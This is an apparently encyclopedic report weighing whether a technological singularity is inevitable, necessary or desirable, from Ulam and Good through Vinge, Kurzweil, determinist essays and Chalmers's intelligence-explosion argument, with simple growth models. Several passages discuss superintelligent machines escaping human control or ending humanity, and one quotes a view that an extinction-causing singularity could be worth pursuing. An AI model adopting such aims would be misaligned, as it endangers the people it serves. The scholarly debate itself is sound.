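# Claims That a Technological Singularity Is Inevitable, Necessary or Desirable

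## What a technological singularity is, and three claims made about it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which greater-than-human intelligence drives change faster than people can control or foresee. Mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists have discussed the idea since the 1950s. Some hold that a singularity will happen, some that humanity needs one, and some that it would be good. These claims are easy to confuse. For example, someone might treat falling computer prices as a reason to welcome superhuman machines, or the badness of ageing as a reason to expect them. Writers have also used the word "singularity" for several different events, so testing such reasoning requires first specifying which one is meant.

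### Versions of the singularity

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe the future of technology is in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, his friend and fellow mathematician, about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam paraphrased the conversation in one sentence, without mentioning thinking machines, a date, or any cause except the general pace of change.

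"Essential singularity" is a term from complex analysis for a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value. A page later Ulam compared von Neumann's political forecasting to analytic continuation, which extends a function beyond its original region but cannot pass through a singularity. So the word probably meant something like "the place where extrapolation stops working". *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016), a report from a London think tank, instead traces the term to black holes, where an event horizon hides whatever lies inside it from observers outside. That image has certainly influenced later usage, but it fits Ulam's wording less well.

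The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intellect far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, he added, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He had described the process in 1959, before he had a name for it, according to the timeline of early ideas in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*. (Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century.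 Nobody did.)

Even Good's version covers more than one kind of event. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, distinguishes explosions by what AI has to improve before each advance speeds up the next. A software explosion requires AI to improve only software. An AI-technology explosion also requires it to improve chip design, and a full-stack explosion requires it to improve chip production as well. The delays differ greatly because training a new model takes much less time than building a new factory. Someone could reasonably doubt that improving software alone would be enough and still expect one of the slower kinds.

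Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made the word "singularity" famous and emphasized the limits of what people can know. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that the old models of the world must be discarded once minds greater than human ones drive progress. He reported that writers of technically careful science fiction had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future" because their extrapolations kept ending in something they could not imagine. He thought the gap between the new minds and people would be roughly like the gap between people and rabbits or chimpanzees. Vinge also accepted Good's runaway, but the limit on prediction does not depend on it. Even if the series stopped after one superhuman mind, ordinary people would still be trying to foresee the decisions of something cleverer than they are.

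Vinge described four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might achieve it, or large computer networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhumanly intelligent, or advances in biology might improve the human brain directly. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

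In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes the singularity as a period, which he puts at around 2045, when technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. He bases this forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He expects the change to follow a smooth curve, with people merging with their machines along the way.

In a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. The wiki of the discussion site LessWrong pairs them with Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. The distinction matters because evidence for one school may not support another. If the price of computation keeps halving every couple of years, that is good evidence for a curve of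 Kurzweil's kind, but very little evidence on whether a machine can design its own successor, since each redesign might be harder than the last. If a laboratory got a machine to redesign itself repeatedly, Good's mechanism would be real, but whether anybody will ever merge with a computer would remain an open question.

The schools conflict over prediction. The strong form of Accelerating Change is the claim that technology follows smooth curves and is therefore predictable, whereas Vinge argued that prediction fails. Any success in forecasting what happens after a singularity would support Kurzweil's view and count against Vinge's.

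Ulam's sentence is different again, because technology could outrun human institutions without any superhuman mind. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, which Vinge thought would by itself bring only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

Eden argues that careful accounts that predict a singularity by the middle of this century share three ideas, which are acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence (an intellect much better than the best humans in practically every field). But he finds that the word covers two quite different scenarios. In the first, the superhuman minds are machines, and writers often treat them as a grave threat. In the second, people amplify their own intelligence until it is superhuman, and writers usually expect an end to disease and ageing. A reason to want the second scenario is not a reason to want the first,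 and much of the disagreement over whether "the singularity" would be good comes from people having different scenarios in mind. Not everyone accepts all three ideas. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because he thinks the change would be one more step among many on a cosmic scale.

Writers still use the term in different ways. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treat "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as names for the same chain of events. Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles* defines the singularity as the emergence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, together with the resulting change in the human condition. Matching humans is a lower bar than Good's. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI,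 said that the world was now in the singularity, but he described the change as one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point. This is the kind of claim Kurzweil makes, and a person could agree with it and still think that no intelligence explosion has begun.

### The three claims

Write S for a singularity, in whichever version, and G for some goal. The claims are then:

- The inevitability claim: S will happen, whatever people choose.
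- The necessity claim: G is reached only if S happens.
- The desirability claim: S would be good.

The claim that a singularity is necessary is incomplete until it specifies a goal. Someone could accept that a singularity is necessary for ending ageing, which is a claim about the limits of medicine, but deny that it is necessary for surviving a nuclear war. Similarly, whether a singularity is desirable depends on the standard of goodness and on whose good counts. Most people assume human welfare is what matters, without noticing the assumption. But Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, wrote that even a singularity certain to exterminate humanity might be a goal for all of humanity to share, because dying to create something better is less pointless than dying of old age.

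A speaker who calls a singularity "necessary" might mean that it is bound to happen, as in "the necessary consequences of a policy", or that it is needed for something, as a visa is necessary for entry to a country. The necessity claim uses the second meaning, and this report uses "inevitable" for the first.

If S is bound to happen, then "G only if S" is true of any goal, since nothing will happen in a world without S. A necessity claim worth arguing about has to mean more than this. It has to mean that the goal can be reached only if the singularity brings it about. Suppose a singularity arrived next year, and the year after, vaccines that people had developed without its help wiped out malaria. The singularity would have come first, but it would not have caused the end of malaria. On this stronger reading, the inevitability claim does not imply the necessity claim. The necessity claim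 does not imply the inevitability claim either, because people do not reach all their goals.

Whether a singularity is desirable is a separate question from whether it is inevitable or necessary. An event can be terrible even if it is certain to happen, and a wonderful one may never happen. An event may also be the only way to reach a good goal and still be bad on balance, if it destroys more than the goal is worth.

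### Possible, feasible, likely, inevitable

Arguments about whether a singularity will happen use four words that are easy to confuse. An event is possible, in the weakest sense, if its description contains no contradiction. It is feasible if people could bring it about by means they have or could develop. It is likely if it has a good chance of happening, given all relevant factors, including what people will probably decide. It is inevitable if it will happen whatever people decide.

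An outcome can be feasible but very unlikely, like paving over Central Park. It can also be almost certain without being inevitable in this sense. Somebody will almost certainly bake bread next year, but bakers could all stop. A single probability also doesn't show why a forecaster is uncertain. Someone who puts a singularity at 60 percent may doubt that anyone can build the machines, or may be sure that people can build them but unsure whether governments will let them.

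Whatever is inevitable will happen, whatever people will bring about is feasible, and whatever is feasible is possible, but the reverse inferences don't hold. Arguing from "feasible" to "inevitable" therefore requires an extra premise about how people behave. Vinge's premise was that every advance in automation gives such an edge over competitors that no ban would hold, so "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". This is conditional inevitability, which is weaker than the inevitability claim. Vinge granted that there might never be a singularity. The philosophers' arguments against machine minds might be sound, or single neurons might compute far more than most researchers supposed, and in that case hardware would level off and nothing would ever "wake up".

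### Who holds which claims

Vinge is the clearest example of someone who thought a singularity could not be stopped, if it was feasible, but did not look forward to it. He listed human extinction among the possible results, and wrote that despite his technological optimism he would be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away than from twenty. He thought people had some influence over the starting conditions, and compared this to the way a small push can set off an avalanche.

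People who look forward to a singularity are called "singularitarians", though the word's meaning has changed. Mark Plus, a member of the Extropian movement of technological optimists, coined it in 1991 for somebody who believes in the concept of a singularity. Yudkowsky's *Principles* defines a singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity", thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable, and wants it for everybody. This excludes anyone who hopes to become a god alone and leave the rest of humanity behind. Kurzweil later applied the word to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it implies for his or her own life, and LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* notes that people now use it without Yudkowsky's particular principles. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, whose writer has the word on a business card, ties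 it to a set of views about the potential emergence of AGI. Transpolitica's companion *Principles* warns that the change is likely to be profoundly bad if people do not pay attention. Broadly, the word now suggests a belief that a singularity is likely and will be good if guided.

The activist Yudkowsky described in 2000 did not think the singularity was fated. The *Principles* treat it as a natural event that happens because people make it happen, unlike destiny, which arrives regardless of what anybody does. Elsewhere in the document, though, Yudkowsky writes that sooner or later someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people can only choose which comes first. By this account, one of the two is inevitable, but the singularity is not, since he thought a war fought with nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could wipe out humanity before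 any superintelligence existed.

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, rejected the claims that a singularity is inevitable and that it is desirable. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000 and reported on by Dixon (2000) in *Manifest Technology*, he warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He argued that, unlike nuclear weapons, these technologies would not require scarce materials or the resources of a large state. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that researchers should give up the most dangerous lines of work, and for scientists to bind themselves by something like a Hippocratic oath. Only part of his argument concerns a singularity, since an engineered plague could kill millions without any superhuman intelligence. Campaigners who now want governments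 to prohibit superintelligence have a narrower target, but they share Joy's assumption that people can choose not to develop a technology.

| Position | Will it happen? | Is it needed? | Would it be good? | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inevitable and dangerous | Yes, if feasible | No such claim | It could end in extinction | Vinge |
| Likely, and good if guided | Probably | Views differ | Yes, with guidance | Singularitarians today |
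| Avoidable and bad | Only if people let it | No | No | Joy; campaigners for prohibition |
| Good but not inevitable | Only if people bring it about | It is the best chance of survival | Yes, in hope, without a guarantee | Yudkowsky in 2000 |
| Needed, and probable | More probably than not | Yes, for human survival | Yes, if the machine is docile | Good |

Of the people in the table, only Good makes the full claim that a singularity is necessary. His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, whereas Yudkowsky's phrase "best chance" allows for other chances. Joy and Vinge both feared for the species but disagreed about whether refusing to develop the technology could work. Joy and Yudkowsky, who published within a few months of each other, agreed that a singularity was not inevitable, but Joy set out to prevent it while Yudkowsky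 tried to hasten it.

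## The case that a singularity is inevitable

Joy and Yudkowsky both assumed that people could affect whether a singularity happens. Other writers deny this, with different degrees of confidence. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide those who expect AI to transform society into a strong camp, who think that it must, and a weak camp, who think that it probably will. Their example of the weak camp is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2009 that such a transformation depends on present trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thought both likely but not guaranteed.

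An exception or two would not refute the weak version, but anyone defending the strong version has to explain why nothing people might do could prevent a singularity.

### The argument from competition

Fisher and Severini credit Vinge with the first published claim that a singularity is inevitable, in 1983. He offered little support for it then. He wrote that nobody could yet predict the process that would bring a singularity about, and that this was not important. By 1993 he had an argument about people, which runs roughly as follows:

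1. Greater-than-human intelligence is feasible.
2. Every advance in automation on the way there gives its owner an edge over rivals.
3. Anyone who gives up such advances therefore loses ground to someone who does not.
4. There is always someone who does not.
5. So people will keep advancing until greater-than-human intelligence exists.

Vinge thought that this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", because a ban would only change who got there first. Premise 2 makes this argument stronger than one about a race for a single prize, because nobody has to want a superintelligence. A company that wants slightly better accounting software and an army that wants slightly better targeting both contribute, and both benefit along the way. Vinge also drew confidence from the number of possible routes to superhuman intelligence, presumably because blocking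 one would leave the others open.

Vinge's claim is conditional on Premise 1. His doubts about that premise drew partly on a workshop that the computer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992, where participants disagreed enormously about the computing power of the brain. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it, and most thought hardware would catch up in ten to forty years. A few suspected that single neurons do far more computation than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of up to ten billion. In that case, hardware progress would stall in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to continue it. Vinge thought this period would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress.

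Later in the same essay, though, he dropped the "if" and called the singularity "an inevitable consequence of humans' natural competitiveness" and of what technology makes possible. Fisher and Severini place him in the strong camp, which fits this sentence better than the conditional claim he had argued for.

Vinge based his dates on the trend in computer hardware, since competition does not supply a timetable. He named specific years, 2005 to 2030, because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "within thirty years" has no fixed deadline if people keep repeating it. As of October 2026, a little over four years of that window remain. If it closes without a singularity, Vinge's forecast will have failed, but his conditional claim could still be true, since competition might just be taking longer.

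Premise 2 assumes that whoever builds the machine gets the edge. Vinge himself gave a reason to doubt this about the final step: he thought an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Borretti (2026) develops the objection in *On Inevitability*. He expects superintelligent machines to create an explosively growing economy in which people probably have no part. If so, a rational competitor wouldn't seek superintelligence, and China has as much reason not to build it as the United States does.

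This is a good reply about the last step if people can tell which step is the last. Vinge suspected they could not, and imagined researchers explaining afterwards that "we were just tweaking some parameters". If he was right, rivals who dread superintelligence could still end up building it as they compete to make one profitable improvement after another. To avoid that, they would have to agree to stop well short of it, while further improvements were still profitable. Whether rivals can do this is a question about history and politics, which Vinge dealt with in two sentences.

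### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) claims that any evolutionary process speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for producing the next. Kurzweil counts technology as such a process. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, and success attracts money, which speeds up progress further. This argument does not depend on how competitors would respond to a ban.

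He put this into equations. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W and that W accumulates at a rate proportional to V. It follows that W grows at a rate proportional to itself:

dW/dt = cW, so W = W₀e^(ct)

This is ordinary exponential growth. If total spending on computers also grows exponentially, as e^(at), then dW/dt = c·e^(at)·W, and the solution is:

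W = W₀ exp[(c/a)(e^(at) − 1)]

Now the exponent grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. (The formula Kurzweil printed at this point reduces to an exponent in t², which is slower, but the curve he fitted to his data is a true double exponential.) The result depends heavily on the assumption that each unit of knowledge is as productive as the last. If W instead grew at a rate proportional to its square root, the first equation would give growth in proportion to t², which is much slower than exponential growth.

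Kurzweil's data came from 49 well-known calculators and computers. The computing speed that $1,000 would buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. No single technology sustained this growth. Each followed an S-curve, in which performance rises slowly, then very fast, and then flattens as engineers exhaust the method. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so, describes only integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to a critic published on Edge, he called the overall pattern a "cascade of S-curves", which innovation turns into continuing exponential growth.

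He also answered the objection that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as happens when rabbits reach a new continent. He thought technology draws on its own growing sophistication and on human ingenuity, both of which he regarded as practically unbounded. By his calculations, the physical limits of matter and energy would not constrain growth until after this century.

The strongest part of this argument is the smoothness of the curve. Every point on it came out of particular people's rivalries and accidents, in a century that included two world wars and a depression. That is impressive evidence that the course of technology does not depend on individual decisions. But nearly everybody in the twentieth century wanted more computing power, and hardly anyone was trying to stop computers from getting cheaper, so the curve is a poor guide to what would happen if powerful governments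 wanted to limit it.

A fitted trend is also not a law. Fisher and Severini cite the example of the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in the early 1900s that coal extraction kept doubling. He inferred a "Law of Acceleration" and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Progress did speed up, but its rate was still finite at the end of 2025.

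It is hard to tell an exponential from an S-curve using only early data. The standard S-curve is L/(1 + e^(−k(t−m))), where L is the ceiling and m the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, this is almost exactly L·e^(k(t−m)), an exponential. When the curve has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, the two formulas differ by only 1 percent, so data up to then give almost no information about the ceiling.

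Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's 2005 book, has long argued that Kurzweil mistakes part of one large S-curve for an endless exponential. Modis holds that anything subject to competition eventually reaches a limit. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling off will take. If that is their only disagreement, whether a singularity comes first can only be estimated, because no law determines it. Modis's curves are estimates too. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to stabilise at around 72 percent of people, but Fisher and Severini note that the American figure is now around 92 percent and still rising.

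Kurzweil needs a reason why a new technology must always be ready when the old one reaches its limits. He offers a list of candidates, including nanotubes and optical computing, and a record of four successful transitions out of four. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude way to estimate an unknown success rate from a few results, gives the next transition a 5 in 6 chance of success, but gives the next five in a row only an even chance.

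Kurzweil forecast that $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain around 2023. He estimated that a brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in every connection. The best consumer graphics card that year cost about $1,600 and performed around 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so he was too optimistic by a factor of twenty or thirty. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every year, that is a delay of only about five years, and Kurzweil said in advance that even large errors in his estimate of the brain would shift his dates by relatively few years. But this defence assumes that the doublings continue on schedule, which his critics dispute.

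Even a perfect forecast of hardware prices would not cover software. Kurzweil accepts that hardware is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence, and in 2001 he expected the software to come mainly from copying the design of the brain.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil still predicts AGI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045, and he calls AGI inevitable. Sarosiek (2025), reviewing the book in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, complains that he does not satisfactorily explain his earlier misses and says his law of accelerating returns has become "a doctrine of faith". This is harsh about the data, which show a real and remarkable trend, but it is a fair criticism of his claim that AGI is inevitable.

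### Discovered or chosen

The most uncompromising recent argument comes from a start-up company, Mechanize, which wants to automate the entire economy. According to Fortune, its founders came from the AI research group Epoch AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, defend technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a course that human choices do little to change. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in the way, but these only delay the water. Their conclusion is about machines that can do every human job, which is close to AGI and does not by itself imply an intelligence explosion. (The essay ends by advertising jobs at the company. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, though not a reason to reject it.)

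Barnett and colleagues start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. They call the resulting structure the "tech tree" and claim that people discover it rather than design it. If so, separate inventors should often find the same thing at about the same time, and they do. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Kelly (2010) quotes a list in which at least six men claim to have independently applied electricity to the railway. He suggests that if history restarted, much the same inventions might appear in much the same order. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought independent discovery was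 the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

Barnett and colleagues find the same pattern in whole societies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had been developing separately from Europe for over ten thousand years. Yet both civilisations had irrigated farms, cities with street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

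These cases are good evidence that few inventions depend on a particular inventor. If Hall had died young, the world would probably have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. The cases are much weaker evidence about whether people can collectively choose not to develop a technology, because Hall and Héroult both lived in societies that wanted cheap aluminium. They are also a selected sample. Historians can count the inventions that several people made, but not easily the ones that people could have made and never did, since most of those left no trace.

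In *Technocalvinism*, Drago describes some that did leave a trace. (He also has a commercial interest, having co-founded a company that wants AI to help workers compete rather than replace them.) Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations developed independently. But the Aztecs, who put wheels on children's toys, never used them for transport. The Maya built raised roads, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no carts. Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push carts and wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He adds that the Greeks made a mechanical astronomical computer in the second century BC, and that nobody built anything similarly complex until at least the fourteenth century AD.

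These examples are a serious problem for the claim that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites are in place. They are less of a problem for the inevitability of a singularity, which would take only one builder anywhere in the world. The wheel did eventually reach Mexican roads. Drago replies that this was diffusion rather than invention, and that answering every missing technology with "give it time" makes determinism unfalsifiable. The distinction between diffusion and invention matters here because Mexico got the wheel from another civilisation, whereas if today's connected world declined to build a superintelligence, there would be no separate civilisation to bring one.

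Besides the tech tree, Barnett and colleagues argue from incentives. They accept that people have held back nuclear power and human cloning, but say the incentives to pursue them were weak, because nuclear power has good substitutes and cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a meaningful advantage. They argue that people cannot forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, and they think AI able to do any job is one. Drago objects that this claim is narrower but still unfalsifiable, because any technology that people fail to develop will turn out, in hindsight, not to have been decisive.

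That charge seems too strong, because people can often measure a technology's advantage beforehand. Physicists in 1940 could roughly estimate what an atomic bomb would do. Critics can look for a technology with a large, fast and widely recognised benefit that people nevertheless gave up for good, and finding one would count against Barnett and colleagues. But once the claim is limited to technologies with such benefits, the tech tree and the Aztecs no longer support it much. It becomes Vinge's argument from competition with more historical evidence.

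Drago also thinks the history of AI shows the effect of choices. Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind modern language models. OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors did not expect a return, and by Drago's account most people there did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. He believes decisions like these brought general intelligence decades closer. Barnett and colleagues instead emphasise how soon GPT-4 followed its prerequisites. They estimate that enough computing power to train it became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Both accounts could be correct, because choices might change the date by decades without changing whether the technology arrives.

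Kulveit raises a different objection in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He accepts that humanity is not currently a very coordinated agent, but argues that the determinists ignore the possibility that this will change, and that a civilisation capable of acting intentionally could steer the course of technological development.

### Completion and thermodynamics

Bostrom's more general technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Like Vinge's claim, it is conditional, and it does not include a date. Someone could accept it and still think that people decide which technologies come first, or that they might stop developing technology.

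The founders of effective accelerationism, a movement that formed online in 2022, start from a hypothesis in physics that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to organise itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. They see life, markets and AI as successive results of this tendency, and conclude that people who resist the growth of intelligence are resisting a bias in nature. Even if the bias is real, it need not lead to superintelligence, since a growing human civilisation without superintelligence would also use more energy every year. Borretti points out that thermodynamics also makes human extinction "inevitable", if one waits long enough. He adds that the historical trends people cite for superintelligence fit several other futures, such as mind uploading, equally well, and that these futures are mutually exclusive.

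### How much work "eventually" does

If a singularity has a 2 percent chance of happening each year until it happens, the chance of a century without one is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, so the chance that one happens is about 87 percent. After two centuries it is 98 percent, and it keeps approaching certainty. This calculation uses no facts about technology, and it works equally well for anything with a constant yearly chance, including a permanent worldwide ban on AI research.

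Now suppose that the chance starts at 2 percent but falls by a tenth each year, to 1.8 percent and then 1.62 percent, perhaps because institutions opposed to the technology get stronger. The yearly chances then add up to only 20 percent over the whole future, and the chance that a singularity ever happens is about 18 percent. With a constant yearly chance of 2 percent, the total reaches 18 percent in the first ten years.

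The event might never happen if the yearly chances have a finite sum and none of them is 100 percent. If the sum is infinite, the event is certain in the limit, but it can take an extremely long time to become likely. For example, if the chance is 2 percent in the first year, 2/2 percent in the second, 2/3 percent in the third, and so on, the sum is infinite, but the event would not reach even odds for about 600 trillion years.

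An event that rules out a singularity for good, such as human extinction, might also happen first. If every year has a 2 percent chance of a singularity and a 1 percent chance of such an event, the singularity comes first only two times in three.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, constant | 18% | 87% | Tends to certainty |
| 2%, falling by a tenth each year | 12% | 18% | 18% |
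| 2% divided by the number of the year | 6% | 10% | Tends to certainty, very slowly |
| 2%, with a 1% chance of something that rules it out | 18% | 63% | 67% |

All these figures assume that a singularity is feasible. For someone who is only 70 percent sure of that, the 87 percent falls to about 61 percent. The first two rows of the table are nearly the same after ten years but very different after a hundred, so a few years of evidence will not easily show which is more accurate. Cheaper hardware and accumulating knowledge raise the yearly chance, while better coordination of the kind Kulveit has in mind would lower it.

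Borretti proposes attaching a number of years to every claim of inevitability. He argues that the word alone covers the whole future of humanity, in which almost anything will happen, so he would instead call an event "n-inevitable", where n is a number of years. He rejects the claim that AGI is 5-inevitable and superintelligence 10-inevitable, because he doubts that something can be inevitable when its development is so centralized. By his account, there are in effect two frontier AI companies, both in the same city. They spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance the frontier slightly, and they depend on a small group of researchers who keep moving between them. He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all once wanted and even North Korea managed to build, while only the United States and China are in the AI race.

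One could add Google and several Chinese laboratories to his count, since they are also building very capable systems, but the list would still be short. A short list makes it much easier for governments to intervene, and it weakens Vinge's premise that there is always someone else. The argument is less persuasive for larger values of n, because computing power has been getting cheaper for more than a century, and a project that costs hundreds of billions of dollars now might cost far less in 2060. Concentration is therefore a good reason to doubt that superintelligence is 10-inevitable, but little reason to doubt that it is 50-inevitable.

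By this standard, Vinge offered n = 37 in 1993, and Kurzweil's date of 2045 is now 19 years away. Barnett and colleagues do not give a number, and the completion conjecture does not include one. The strong version also requires that the chance of a singularity stay close to 100 percent even if the most powerful governments spent the century trying to prevent it. A forecaster who puts an 87 percent chance on a singularity this century, given what people will probably do, holds the weak version. Fisher and Severini suspect that belief in inevitability raises the odds, because competitors who are convinced somebody will build AGI rush to be first. They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe that it was.

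## Whether a singularity is feasible at all

Vinge's argument from competition and Bostrom's completion conjecture give reasons to expect a singularity only if people could bring one about. Most of the dispute over whether they could concerns the intelligence explosion. Many critics grant that people could build a machine about as good as they are at designing machines, but doubt that its successors would keep improving fast enough, and for long enough, to far surpass people.

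### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the case for an explosion in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He writes "AI" for a machine with human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
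2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to build better ones, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Because the argument assumes there are no defeaters, it is about feasibility, and someone who expects a worldwide ban to succeed can still accept all of it.

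For Premise 1, Chalmers argues that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. He also argues that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. (This assumes that a computer can reproduce whatever makes a brain intelligent, which some people defend by saying that no other theory of the mind is on offer.)

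Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't adjust it to get a child more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. He thinks machine learning would probably be extendible, because people could soon improve the learning algorithm.

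Premise 3 depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always yields at least an equal gain in the power to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers, the thesis implies that it is also at least 10 percent better at designing machines. It can therefore build a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 73 generations, the machines are a thousand times more intelligent than the people who designed the first AI+.

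The number of generations doesn't determine how long they take, since 73 generations could take 73 years or 7,300. Chalmers therefore also considers machines that get faster. If the first redesign takes two years and each generation works twice as fast as the one before, the redesigns take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... years, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would stop this series, but his argument only requires the machines to get far beyond human intelligence before that happens.

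The induction is valid, so the argument for Premise 3 depends on whether the proportionality thesis holds at every step. As his main evidence, Chalmers says that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024) objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so his case cannot show that gains stay proportionate after dozens of redesigns. Thorstad also objects that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so the example is about design skill, not intelligence. Chalmers could restate the argument in terms of design skill, but Turing's computers had no obvious design skill of their own.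 Thorstad seems right on both points, which doesn't refute the proportionality thesis but leaves it without much support.

### One exponent

A simple equation shows how much depends on whether improvement gets easier or harder:

dI/dt = c·I^(1+e)

Here I is the level of machine intelligence, c sets the pace, and e describes how the difficulty changes as machines improve. Dividing by I gives a proportional growth rate of c·I^e. This rate rises with I if e is positive, stays constant if e is zero, and falls if e is negative. Starting from I = 1, the solution is exp(ct) when e is zero. Otherwise it is:

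I = (1 − e·c·t)^(−1/e)

If c is 0.5 a year, three values of e give these results:

| Year | e = 0.2 | e = 0 | e = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 32 | 12 | 7.6 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 90 | 25 |
| 10 | Infinite | 148 | 32 |

With e = 0.2, each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the one before, and the expression in brackets reaches zero at year 10. With e = −0.2, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer. After one year the highest and lowest curves differ by only about 5 percent, so someone living through that year could hardly tell which curve they were on.

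Chalmers's 10 percent gain per generation corresponds to e = 0 if generations take equal time, and to a positive e if they get shorter. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a model with e = 1. He assumes that a machine applies design effort in proportion to its intelligence, and that the effort needed for each further gain falls in proportion to 1/I. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months.

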